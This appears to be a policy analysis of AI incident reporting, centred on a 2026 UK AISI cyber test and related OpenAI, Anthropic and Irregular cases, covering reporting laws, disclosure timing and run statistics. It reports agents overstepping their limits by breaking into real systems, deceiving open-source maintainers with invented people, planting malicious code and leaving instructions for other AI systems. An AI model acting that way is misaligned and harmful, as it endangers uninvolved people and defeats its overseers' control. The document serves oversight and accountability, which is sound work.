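Most of the public record therefore came from Anthropic, which had chosen to publish a good deal. This doesn't show that its models misbehave more than others, since a company that published nothing would not appear in that part of the list. The two privately shared events are also weak evidence of how many events the companies knew about. METR let participants redact or anonymise their non-public information, and it says it can't rule out much more severe events that companies did not report or did not catch.

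METR's criterion suits a catalogue for studying what agents do, but it would make a poor legal trigger for reporting. It depends on what the user intended and whether the agent acted knowingly, and people could argue about either for weeks while a deadline passed. An institute could more easily adopt the severity grading, by keeping a broad internal log and using each entry's severity to decide who should hear about it.

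### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly chosen harm, or something close to it, as the threshold for reporting, and have placed the duty to report on companies. The laws below differ in their deadlines, but none of those already enacted requires an outside evaluator such as AISI to report an incident in its own tests.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who is bound | Is a government evaluator covered? | Status |
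|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No, unless it provides such a model itself | Duty applies since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
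| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers of frontier models | No, unless it develops such a model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California since amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on large companies | No, unless it develops such a model | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
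| UK plan of October 2026 | "Serious incidents and near misses", with no settled definition | None settled for AI incidents | To be settled in later rules | Unsettled | In the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, before Parliament in late November 2026 |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to report incidents only if their models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones on the European market. These providers must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, does. Companies that follow it have two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen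 for the other serious harms. They can complete the report later.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
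- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Only the fourth kind doesn't require harm. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is sensible because testers would otherwise have to report every test that elicited deception.

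Reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. A developer can therefore comply without the public learning anything about the particular incident, although the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. The office must also accept reports from members of the public, who have no duty to report.

New York's RAISE Act requires faster reporting than California's law. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 also covered some events that caused no harm, such as a model acting without a user's request, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments brought the definition closer to California's, which moved it away from covering near misses.

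If AISI is right that no harm resulted, the July incident would probably not have been reportable under any of these three laws, even by the developers of the models involved. California's clause on deception would not have applied, because the agent deceived volunteers on GitHub, not Anthropic. The laws would cover a disaster and perhaps some warning signs inside a company, but largely not an agent's failed attempt to compromise a stranger's software.

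### The British plan to include near misses

On 12 October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", Infosecurity Magazine reported. He also wanted to ensure that serious AI incidents "can be properly reviewed".

The government's *Summary of the Bill* presents it as a reform of the 2018 rules that protect services such as electricity, water and the NHS from cyberattacks. It was not originally about AI. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill required organisations in scope to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025).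 It extended the existing rules to larger data centres, managed IT providers and designated critical suppliers, among others. AISI does not obviously fit any of these categories. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) notes that in September the government widened the data that providers must consider when deciding whether to report.

Parliament had already considered a reporting test based on novelty. In February 2026 a committee of MPs debated amendments by Iqbal Mohamed that would have made AI-related "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" a factor in deciding whether an incident was significant. They expressly included failures whose impact had been mitigated or prevented, so they also covered near misses. Under another of his amendments, technical information about incidents involving AI would have gone to AISI within 72 hours. Narayan,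 who answered for the government, objected that the Bill did not single out any source of risk and that singling out AI would give it undue priority, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The MP who had moved the amendments on Mohamed's behalf withdrew the lead one.

Eight months later, the same minister proposed AI provisions for the same Bill, after a summer in which agents had broken into real organisations during tests. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents occur and stop them recurring. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would give ministers very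 broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Bill was still going through Parliament four days later, when Business Quarter published *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the Bill passes quickly, the detailed rules will largely determine which events must be reported. Neal Swaelens, who runs the security company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that success would depend on which organisations the rules cover, what counts as "frontier" and how they define an incident. He also said that a reporting duty needs to be accompanied by proper oversight of agents while they run. This is a fair point, because a 24-hour deadline that starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident does little if that takes months.

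The drafters will also have to decide whether AISI should report its own incidents or be exempt. AISI deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour, some of its work is sensitive, and a badly drafted duty could discourage the difficult tests that the government set it up to run. These are mainly reasons to exempt planned behaviour inside a contained test and to let some reports stay confidential. They don't justify an exemption when an agent contacts strangers, since having a public body as the tester doesn't make those people any safer.

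The case for including AISI would grow if it gained legal powers over companies, because it would then be awkward for AISI to hold them to a stricter standard than itself. Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. AISI could publish its own threshold without waiting for legislation, and name someone outside the institute to receive the reports it decides not to make public.

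## Telling those affected and choosing when to publish

An institute that decides to report an event has to choose whom to tell first. Before AISI published its account of the July incident on 4 August, it contacted the cyber authorities, GitHub and other parties that its agents had affected. It was right to tell the public last, though its post doesn't date most of the earlier contacts.

### Who can act on the news

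A sensible order for telling people depends on what each recipient can do. The institute's own security team comes first because it can stop the runs and preserve the records. In July this step took no time because the security team had raised the alert itself. Internal reporting can go wrong in a larger organisation. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an internal team noticed around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of those messages.

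The next party to tell is the model's developer, which can check whether the same model is misbehaving for other customers. It may also have the agent's full reasoning, whereas AISI had only summaries. But the developer has a commercial interest in how the incident is reported, and AISI needs its goodwill. An institute can reasonably ask the developer for evidence and corrections, provided it doesn't wait for the developer's approval before telling the people affected.

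As the platform, GitHub could suspend the agents' accounts, delete what they had posted and contact the users they had approached. Speed mattered even after AISI had stopped the agents, because the instructions they had left for other AI systems could still take effect until someone removed them.

AISI notified GitHub before publishing, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. The two organisations then removed the material together and notified the users the model had interacted with. Removing the material also gave those users some privacy. The extracts that Willison reproduces from the technical report use labels such as PERSON_C instead of names, but they quote the conversation, so anyone could have found the people by searching for the quoted words while the original page was online.

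The agent had emailed both maintainers, so AISI probably had their addresses and could have written to them directly. Going through GitHub was probably wiser, because the maintainers had just heard from several invented people and might have thought an unexpected email claiming to come from the British government was also fake. AISI says it also contacted "other affected parties", but its post doesn't identify them.

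Ministers and cyber authorities can warn other organisations and look for related attacks. One member of staff can call them while another writes to the platform, so they needn't be told last. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on the day it detected the incident. According to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted beneath Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), AISI also promptly brought in others, including the government's cyber coordination centre, the models' developers and the American institute, CAISI.

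A message sent to the wrong part of a government can take much longer to reach the right people. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported the breach in September by emailing an address that the agency responsible, Services Australia, kept for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but the agency was also slow to follow up. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, says Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve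 days after the email arrived. AISI can easily reach its own ministers, but it could face the same difficulty if its agents affected an organisation abroad.

The authorities also made public statements about the summer's incidents. In the NCSC's statement, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called them a serious reminder of the risks and asked for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected. He did not mention AISI, but his warning that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" describes AISI's weakness in July quite exactly.

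Narayan, the AI minister, was kinder to AISI. The day after publication, he told The Indian Express that the models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions" and that AISI had caught the behaviour and stopped it quickly. AISI did stop it quickly once it noticed, but noticing took three days. AISI was also more cautious than the minister about how far the agent understood what it was doing. Ministers will comment as soon as an incident becomes public, so the institute needs to brief them on what it doesn't yet know.

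### Measuring the delays

Three intervals show where time was lost:

- **Event to detection** runs from the agent's or intruder's first harmful or unauthorised act to the alert or review that led the organisation to the incident. It mainly reflects the quality of monitoring.
- **Detection to private notice** ends when the organisation first tells an affected outside party. It shows how long that party went without a chance to protect itself.
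- **Detection to publication** ends when anyone makes the organisation's role in the incident public.

All dates in the table are in 2026, and an empty cell means that the date or interval is unknown.

| Case | Event began | Detected | Affected party told | Made public | Event to detection | Detection to private notice | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber test | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 3 days | 7 days at most | 7 days |
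| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September | 55 days at most | At least 29 days | At least 42 days |
| Google's test | May | | | | | | |
| METR's stolen key | March | | | 31 August | About 3 weeks | | More than 4 months |

AISI's private notice is the one to GitHub, since the NCSC was not a victim.

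The Hugging Face figures depend heavily on what counts as detection. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its own systems, and the company linked the activity to Hugging Face only the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline but resumed cyber testing on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

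OpenAI took 23 days to tell Hugging Face, counting from 27 June. That count is partly unfair, because there was no intrusion to report in June. But an organisation that dates detection from its last alert instead of its first will look slower to notice and quicker to tell people. It therefore helps to look for the earliest signal in an incident report as well as the official detection date.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but may have known about it earlier. The agent got in early on 19 June Australian time, so the day counts can differ by one depending on the time zone used. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public at a press appearance in New York, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

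Little is known about the timing of Google's case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini model gained access to three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. It doesn't say when Google noticed the access or told the companies.

In METR's case, human attackers stole a key that gave METR access to publicly available models and used it for about three weeks. METR (2026) says it alerted the AI company concerned, but gives no date. It then took months to publish, which is easier to excuse because it found no sign that the attackers had reached anything beyond that key. METR describes its security measures as of 30 July, so it had probably drafted much of the post a month before publishing it. It also showed the text to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

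AISI took a week to publish and OpenAI took two days in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI had less choice. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long once it had told the company. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the breach, and OpenAI took nearly a month to tell the victim. AISI was under less pressure than OpenAI was in the Hugging Face case because, although the agent's proposed code change was visible on GitHub, its accounts had invented names. On this evidence, AISI's week compares well with OpenAI's timing.

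### The case for speed and the case for waiting

The best reason to publish early is to warn other testers. AISI said other evaluators commonly used the same settings, so one of them could have had the same kind of incident while AISI was still writing its report.

Early disclosure also helps an organisation keep people's trust. Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government and called how it did so unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models were. Even an early notice would do little to answer that suspicion if it gave no supporting detail.

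The usual argument for waiting to publish is that the facts are incomplete. On the morning of 28 July AISI knew about one bad run, and its review eventually found ten. Hugging Face also revised its account as it learned more. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company issued a first notice on 16 July and a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the length of the attack and its description of the data involved. On 30 July it also corrected what it had said about third parties, clarifying that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the cyber test OpenAI had been running, had no part in OpenAI's deployment. Such an error can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Dubach thinks Hugging Face was right to admit in its first notice that it was still assessing the effects on customers.

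Incomplete facts are a much weaker reason to delay telling the victim. OpenAI told Australian officials that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny relays a later post in which OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The victim may also hold the missing evidence. OpenAI had approached Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) gives the date as 16 July.) On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. From this, OpenAI realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

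Publicity can expose victims further by leading readers to a maintainer's page or telling attackers about an unfixed flaw. In Australia, cybersecurity staff began confirming the flaw on 14 September, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. This risk is a good reason to delay a public statement for a while, but it makes telling victims privately more urgent, because they can't fix a flaw they don't know about.

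Whether publication would help copycats depends on the method. OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a widely used software tool, and OpenAI worked with the tool's maker to check the patches. Publishing full instructions before those patches were ready would have been reckless. AISI's agent mainly used fake accounts and a disguised code change, which human attackers already understand, and there was no patch to wait for. AISI had more reason to withhold details about the people involved than about the technique.

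Legal risk also encourages delay, since a frank account may become evidence against whoever ran the test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists evidence and contracts among the issues these incidents raise. In Australia, the deputy prime minister said the Medicare breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the government asked a taskforce to look into it. OpenAI's delay did not prevent that inquiry, and it gave ministers a second complaint. A public body has an even weaker case for staying silent on legal grounds, because the people who might have a claim against it need to know what happened.

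### A short notice first

An organisation can avoid much of this conflict by publishing in stages. It can put out a short notice within days, covering what happened, what affected people should do and what remains unknown. It can then publish a fuller report once investigators have checked the details, and issue later updates to add findings and correct mistakes.

Hugging Face's first notice did this reasonably well. The company published it the same week it detected the intrusion, according to the opening reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, and gave an address for anyone who thought they were affected. Users could take these steps without knowing who the attacker was.

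Publishing in stages can also let an organisation satisfy the demand for openness with very little information and then take its time over the rest. OpenAI (2026) issued a first notice on 21 July and promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's 29 July update unfavourably with Hugging Face's much fuller account. OpenAI also presented a timeline at a security conference in early August and published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice. The wait was probably defensible given the number of systems involved, but OpenAI had given outsiders no date to hold it to.

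On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", on which OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. None of the six incident reports released with the framework appeared to cover the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia only six days earlier, so it may have been right not to go public yet. But "as soon as possible" is too vague to be much use. A better rule would set a deadline for the public notice and let the victim ask for a short extension, much as the statutory schemes set a deadline for a first report and accept the details later.

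AISI only partly followed the staged model. It told some of the parties privately, then published its post and a 35-page technical report together on 4 August, without a short public notice beforehand. It promised further findings and published some in October. The report took only a week to produce, and readers could examine the evidence at once. But testers outside AISI's contacts had no warning during that week. They could learn from OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July and Anthropic's of 30 July, but neither prepared them for an agent that invented people to win an argument.

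AISI could have published a few sentences on 29 July advising evaluators to restrict internet access during cyber tests, without waiting for a final count of runs or actions. The best objection is that reporters would have started looking for the project while the malicious code and the maintainers' conversation were still on GitHub. That would justify waiting until GitHub had removed the material, but not necessarily until 4 August. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of its key events to the minute. If AISI's post had done the same for its notice to GitHub and the removal, readers could tell how much of the week was needed to protect the people involved.

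## Writing the public report

AISI's technical report is a better guide to the July incident than the accompanying post for general readers. The post, which is probably what most people read, omits several facts from the report that make the agent look less competent or AISI's mistakes more important.

### What a reader needs

An outside reader judging an incident needs to know how serious it was and how far the testers caused it. The table lists nine things that help, and what AISI's two documents provide on each. Besides the extracts Willison reproduces, two accounts of the technical report are especially useful. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, written for the security company Socket, goes through the report, and a reader's comment under Schneier's post summarises the report's event tables and quotes from the prompt.

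| Item | Why a reader needs it | AISI's post | AISI's technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | To see what the agent could reach and what the testers had told it | Internet on, filters off; no prompt text | Adds the exact prompt; five of the seven models stay unnamed |
| Timeline | To see how long strangers were exposed | First and last dates, and the one-hour shutdown | Adds a timeline of the worst run |
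| Counts | To work out rates | Runs and actions, with a split for two models; no number for faulty prompts | Adds tables of individual events |
| Severity method | To separate serious acts from trivial ones | AISI judged each event's potential for harm, but gives no scale | Rates one run as the most severe |
| Causes | To see what the testers could have prevented | Four factors | Five possible factors, and the prompt error's place in the worst runs |
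| Effects on others | To check a claim of no harm | "Limited" effects, not described | Describes the effects |
| Unknowns | To know what may change | What the agent believed; how likely such behaviour is elsewhere | Adds whether people opened the agent's files |
| Changes | To hold the institute to them | Three lessons, without dates | Network limits, live monitoring, stronger isolation |
| Material withheld | To know what nobody outside can check | No statement | Labels in place of people's names; reasoning in summary form |

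### What AISI left out of the post

AISI's post describes an agent trying to get malicious code into a real project. Its most misleading omission is that the agent had picked the wrong project and that its plan could not have got it into the range. Someone who reads only the post might reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 had found a way into a protected network through one of its suppliers.

The post also attributes the limited damage partly to a member of the public opening the suspicious code in an isolated environment, but it omits that the agent could briefly run commands there. Gooding adds that the agent sent five file transfers under invented names, two of them carrying malicious code, and that AISI could not establish whether the recipients opened them. AISI should have stated that uncertainty next to its finding of no harm, because it bears directly on the finding.

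The post lists the agent's persistence first among the causes, as if it were simply a trait of the model. But according to the comment beneath Schneier's post, the prompt asked for persistence: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work – try different methods and tools". This instruction is reasonable in a capability test, since testers don't want an agent to stop at the first obstacle. However, it makes AISI's description of the deception as "unprompted" a little too favorable to AISI, because the prompt told the agent to keep trying different methods, though not to deceive anyone.

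The post also doesn't say which runs had faulty prompts, which makes it hard to weigh AISI's caveat that agents also overstepped with adequate instructions. Gooding says the two most serious Mythos 5 runs were among those with faulty prompts. In both, the prompt wrongly said that the machine the agent was meant to break into first was out of scope. The same comment on Schneier's post explains that testers had sometimes given agents on the new range the instructions for the old one.

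So the runs that AISI cites as evidence that the prompt error doesn't explain the behaviour were the less serious ones. The error might therefore explain much of the worst behaviour, though many people given an impossible task would say it was impossible rather than deceive a stranger.

AISI deserves credit for publishing the prompt. Schneier contrasts this with the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not let readers see the exact prompt. After reading AISI's prompt, he thinks the models broke no rules and only found loopholes in them. That may be too lenient, since one agent invented a witness to vouch for its own malware, but he could make the argument only because AISI had published the evidence.

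Both documents omit the names of the five models that took no unsanctioned actions. Without the names, a reader can't tell whether those models behaved better than Mythos 5 or were too weak to try anything ambitious. A developer may have asked for confidentiality, which would be a fair reason, but AISI could have said so. Both documents also lack the agents' full reasoning, because AISI did not have it in August.

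Masking people's names was clearly right, though it may not have done much to hide their identities. SC Media gives names for two projects that the agent targeted for infection. If those names are real, anyone could look up who maintains the projects.

### One incident or nineteen actions

The July events can be counted as one incident, four behaviours, ten runs or 19 actions. All four counts are correct, but they suit different purposes. The AI Incident Database lists the case as a single incident, which is sensible for a catalogue of how often tests go wrong. A developer trying to fix a model would care more about the four behaviours. The run is the best unit for calculating a rate, since AISI knows how many runs there were and each one either went out of bounds or did not.

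Actions are a poor basis for a rate because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. The commenter on Schneier's post lists seven in the worst run, including researching the maintainers and setting up an email service. Another analyst could count all seven as one attack, or count every deceptive message separately. The count of seven is also hard to reconcile with AISI's post, which attributes the 19 actions primarily to a single line of activity by one agent, because seven is well under half of 19. AISI may have meant Mythos 5 across several runs, but a reader would naturally take "one agent" to mean one run.

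The choice of denominator matters as much. AISI's staff reviewed 212,840 messages, according to Gooding, so there was one unsanctioned action for roughly every 11,200 messages, which sounds negligible. Per run, about one in twelve went wrong. For Mythos 5 alone it was about one in five:

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
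| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2 per cent depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it doesn't describe any particular model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and gone wrong at that model's observed rate, about 26 would have been affected instead of ten.

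The last column shows how uncertain a rate is when it comes from so few runs. If x of n runs were affected, the observed rate p is x/n. For 95 per cent confidence z is 1.96, and the Wilson interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For Mythos 5 this gives 23.3 per cent, plus or minus 11.9 points. The formula also works for a count of zero, where the simplest textbook method would give an interval of zero width. A model that oversteps in 8 per cent of runs could plausibly go 44 runs without doing so, so the zero counts for the other five models don't show that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

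The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing. Fisher's exact test gives about a 1 in 50 chance of a split at least this uneven if the two models had the same underlying rate and the runs were independent.

### Why the runs were not independent

That calculation and the intervals above assume that no run influenced another. But some of the agents shared a GitHub account after one of them publicly posted the account's credential.

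Four of the ten affected runs used that account, including the only one involving GPT-5.6 Sol. If the first agent had kept its credential private, the other three might have stayed within bounds, and the counts could have been as low as seven of 43 for Mythos 5 and zero of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They might equally have overstepped in some other way. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also signed up for six outside services, and it did not obviously need anyone else's account to do that.

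Runs also shared faults that AISI had built into the test. Any agent that searched for the range's fictional keyword could come across the same unlucky project, and any agent with the wrong instructions faced the same apparently impossible task. Runs with a common fault tend to go wrong together, so 43 of them provide less information than 43 independent runs would, and the true intervals are wider than those in the table. If, for illustration, the Mythos 5 runs carried only as much information as half as many independent runs, the interval would stretch from about 9 to 42 per cent.

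Wider intervals would not correct for bias, though. If Mythos 5 received more than its share of the faulty prompts, its rate is too high compared with the other models' rates, however many runs there were. AISI's post doesn't break down the runs in enough detail to settle this. A small table could have shown, for each model, how many runs used each range, how many had the wrong instructions, and how many of those went out of bounds. That would have helped readers more than another page of narrative, and it would have let them check AISI's claim that the prompts don't fully explain what happened.

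Even a perfectly accurate rate would apply only to this test. AISI cautions that it saw few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

### The companies' accounts

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about the AISI incident, and each put more weight on the conditions of the test than AISI did.

OpenAI covered the incident in a note on tests by outside evaluators. The note described incidents in which OpenAI's models accessed the public internet with reduced safeguards, in configurations unlike ordinary deployment. That is accurate, and OpenAI's model was responsible for only two of the 19 actions. But AISI had allowed internet access, and the problem was what the agents did online.

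The same note disclosed a second case, from Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cyber risks. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI explains that Irregular meant to run its hacking exercise offline, but a misconfiguration left an internet connection open. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited a real website that it wrongly treated as part of the exercise. In one respect this was worse than AISI's case, because the attack on an uninvolved party succeeded.

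In both cases, an invented name that matched a real one led an agent to a stranger. Either account alone could be put down to bad luck, but together they suggest searching for every fictional name before a test begins, which takes little effort.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the three incidents the company reported in July to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. It also notes that Mythos 5 had internet access by design in the AISI case. Both statements are true, and both place the error in someone else's set-up. But Anthropic also acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

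Anthropic's first detailed assessment of its models' behavior covered four incidents in tests by one evaluation partner and left out the AISI case. Anthropic said it planned to assess AISI's transcripts too, and it has since published that analysis, which Järviniemi and colleagues mention in AISI's later study.

In the summary of its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI states plainly that its models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks, and says that it worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its findings. An adviser working with the company under investigation is not an independent reviewer. Still, AISI's August post mentions no outside check on its findings beyond the METR review it hoped to arrange.

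### The press and the charge of advertising

Several outlets reported the incident carefully. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes AISI's admission that it didn't know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Scientific American mentions that general monitoring had flagged the incident and that AISI had found no evidence of harm.

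SAN's *What is ‘Social Engineering?’* wrongly reported that 19 of the 122 tests involved unsanctioned action, or 15.6 per cent, nearly double the real rate. AISI may be partly to blame, because the technical report's summary, as Willison quotes it, states that AISI "found 19 instances" of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts, and a hurried reader could easily take that to mean 19 attempts. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* made a different mistake and described all 19 as attempted attacks, though they included actions like looking up a maintainer. If an institute expects journalists to quote one sentence, that sentence should include the number of affected runs.

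News coverage often used stronger language than AISI did. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, wrote that the models "went rogue". Liu and Gold, writing for CNN, called the case the latest example of a model going rogue, though they also reported that the testers had lowered the safeguards. "Rogue" wrongly suggests that the models escaped.

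Lowenstein Sandler suggests that it may be more useful to see the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as separate kinds of failure with different remedies and legal consequences. That seems right. Press accounts tended to treat the summer's incidents as a series that kept getting worse, but AISI's agents arguably did less damage than OpenAI's had done weeks earlier. They differed in that they deceived people, which was new.

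Some critics doubted the motives behind such reports. Constellation Research compared OpenAI and Anthropic to duelling banjos and asked whether Anthropic's disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". The suspicion has some basis, since a company selling an AI system for security work benefits when the public learns that the system can plan an attack for a day and a half and argue its way past objections. A commenter on Schneier's post made nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of runaway AI helps large companies avoid responsibility for what their products do.

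AISI is less open to either charge because it sells no models, and because it admitted its own mistakes and stressed how unusual the conditions were, which an advertiser would have left out. These caveats have continued to appear since the first week's news. *Deviant Machines* (2026), an academic paper comparing several such incidents, repeats the open connection, the disabled filters and the faulty prompts alongside the agent's deception.

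AISI has its own interest here, since evidence that models are dangerous is also evidence that the country needs AISI. Its post calls the agents' conduct "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and says it surfaced in a controlled evaluation, though the evaluation was not controlled in the way that mattered to the two maintainers. In a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular similarly said that what its tests had uncovered only further demonstrated the need for rigorous testing. The claim may be true, but a tester could make it after any accident, however careless the tester had been.

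Readers who suspect that a report is advertising can check whether it describes the model's mistakes as fully as its successes. AISI's technical report does this fairly well. It explains the mistaken target and, according to the comment on Schneier's post, records that Mythos 5 failed to complete the exercise in every run where it overstepped, partly because some agents used up their compute allowance. AISI's post omits both details, which makes Mythos 5 look more formidable than the evidence does.

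### Comparing institutes

Outsiders could compare incidents more easily if evaluators reported them in the same form. A year before the July incident, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes were insufficient for understanding what agents do. They wanted structured information about each incident, such as the user's prompt. AISI's case supports their argument, since knowing the prompt changes how one interprets the worst run.

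A common form could be short. It would need only the nine items in the first table, with the number of runs broken down by model and by any known fault in the set-up, and a one-line reason for each piece of information withheld. The international network of institutes would be well placed to agree on the form, because its members already run joint tests and discuss how to measure agents. Each institute could still add its own narrative.

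It is unclear how AISI's openness compares with that of its counterparts in the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia. Counting published incidents wouldn't settle this, because an institute that has published none may give its agents no internet access, or may have kept an incident private. Readers could compare the institutes better if each published how many of its agent runs it had reviewed.

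## Investigating why the agents acted as they did

AISI's August documents gave readers a fair idea of what the agents had done but could not establish why. An agent might attack a stranger because it mistakes the stranger for part of the exercise, because it gives little weight to harm, or because there seems to be no other way to complete the task. The transcript could look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies would differ. Clearer signs of what is real may help an agent that is mistaken but will do little for one that gives little weight to harm.

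AISI left the question open in August. Anthropic had been less careful in July, when it described its own incidents as closer to operational failures and said its Claude models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), conceding that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

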